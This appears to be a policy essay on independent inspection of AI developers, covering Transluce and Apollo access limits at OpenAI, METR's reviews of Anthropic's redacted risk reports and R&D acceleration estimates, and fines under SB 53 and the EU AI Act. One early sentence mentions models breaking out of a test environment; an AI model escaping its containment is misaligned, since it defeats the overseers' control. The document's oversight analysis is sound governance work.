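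Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can't include the results. This restriction matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, as happened when models broke out of OpenAI's test environment. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is part of the organisation under inspection.

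Apollo faces a different restriction. It can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if it verifies the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of a true account that Apollo cannot verify independently.

Apollo negotiated a partial remedy that lets it say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce will likewise report which requests for access OpenAI declined. These rights do little harm to an honest company, because it can refuse for a good reason and explain it. They make repeated refusals visible even when the underlying evidence stays secret.

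### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an assessor's access matters and that redaction can weaken the result. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff that METR considered too small and too crudely worded, and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

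METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because other evidence had since appeared. It published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see both what METR had criticised and what the company intended to fix.

The review of the next report, from August, was more consequential. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR could read, was just below two, and Anthropic added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private figures that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

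The public sentence was literally compatible with that figure, and Anthropic had thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

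Nobody outside the company could have found this from the public report alone. METR needed the private version for comparison. Anthropic provided it and much more, including training metrics, forecasts and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented".

METR published a broader assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day, 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a rate of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. But they disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

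Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the material could help other developers move faster. A company worried about a race and one worried about its profits would both want to keep such information secret, so the reason doesn't help to tell them apart. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

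METR limited the harm from redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It would be better to give the complete report to a government body that could check whether the redactions hid commercial secrets or embarrassing facts. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version.

At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Five days after METR's assessment appeared, the company said it had met the threshold. METR's inspection may have prompted this change in conduct, but Anthropic's own measurements could also explain it.

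Anthropic allowed METR to publish an unwelcome conclusion, which is fairly good evidence that it accepted real scrutiny. The evidence would be stronger if the conclusion had clearly hurt the company. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and some investors may have been pleased to learn that its models were improving twice as fast. A finding that Anthropic had ignored a security failure would be a harder test of its willingness to let METR publish.

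### Penalties in California and the European Union

METR can criticise Anthropic but cannot make it do anything. Legal penalties can make a company comply if they are large enough and the company expects someone to discover the breach.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
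| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| What can lead to a fine | Failing to publish required documents or report a serious incident, making false statements about risk, or breaking the company's own framework | Breaking the Act's duties, ignoring requests for information, or refusing access to a model |
| Power over the model | None under SB 53's penalty clause | The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw it |

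A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Under the EU's rules, the same company could face a fine of $1.5 billion. A company interested only in money will comply if

chance of a fine × size of the fine > saving from breaking the rule

Suppose skipping a safeguard would save a company $30 million. A single $1 million fine would not deter the company even if California were certain to catch the violation, although fines for many violations, a lawsuit or bad publicity might. The full EU fine would deter it if the chance of being fined were above 2%. If the AI Office usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, that chance would have to be above 20%.

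Inspection raises the chance of a fine, so it matters most when fines are moderate. SB 53 does not require audits, so the attorney general depends more on companies' own reports and on employees who come forward. The law protects those employees from retaliation, but they can only report what they happen to see.

If the fine for refusing inspection were much smaller than the fine for a serious breach, a company with damaging records would refuse and pay the smaller fine. The EU avoids this problem on paper by setting the same maximum fine for both.

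Once the law requires inspection, a company's acceptance no longer reveals anything about its motives, because genuine and strategic companies both have to accept. But inspection gives officials direct evidence of conduct, which is usually more useful. They can still learn something about motives from what a company offers beyond the legal minimum, such as access to unreleased models.

### Forum rules that make obstruction costly

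A drafting group cannot fine its members, but its rules affect how much a company gains by obstructing the others. The Do Not Track group repeatedly missed deadlines, and members who were content with the status quo lost nothing. The EU's code of practice for AI models also missed its first deadline, in May 2025. But the AI Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules if the code was not ready by 2 August, and the drafters finished on 10 July. One comparison can't prove that this threat got the code finished, particularly because the code, unlike the Do Not Track standard, had independent drafters.

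The Commission's power worked as a default, a text that applies if a group fails to agree. Suppose a compromise would cost a company 6 and the default would cost it 10. If the company thinks the default will take effect with probability *q*, blocking the compromise has an expected cost of 10*q*. It should accept the compromise if

10q > 6, which means q > 60%

A default that officials seem unlikely to use will not stop companies from obstructing. A very strict one would give campaigners a reason to stall if they prefer it to any likely compromise. The best default is one that both sides would rather avoid, and a regulator is better placed to write it than either side.

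Publishing positions makes obstruction easier to see. A chair could require members to put their names to their objections, give reasons and propose replacement wording, and could refuse to reopen a settled issue without new facts. Germany's lobbying register shows that publishing companies' written requests need not stop those companies from taking part. But a company may be less candid about its own failures in a published document, so a forum might also need private technical sessions, with a public summary of what each company asked for.

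Expulsion is the hardest penalty to use. Responsible Care's trade association never expelled a member in the programme's first decade, partly because of antitrust law. An association that expels a member also loses that member's fees, and the expelled company may be free to ignore every promise it made as a member.

Smaller penalties are more believable. A forum could suspend the vote of any member that misses a reporting deadline and restore it when the report arrives. For serious breaches, it could follow the nuclear industry's example by agreeing in advance to send the assessor's findings to a regulator. Companies would have to accept that rule when they joined, before any of them knew whose findings the forum would send.
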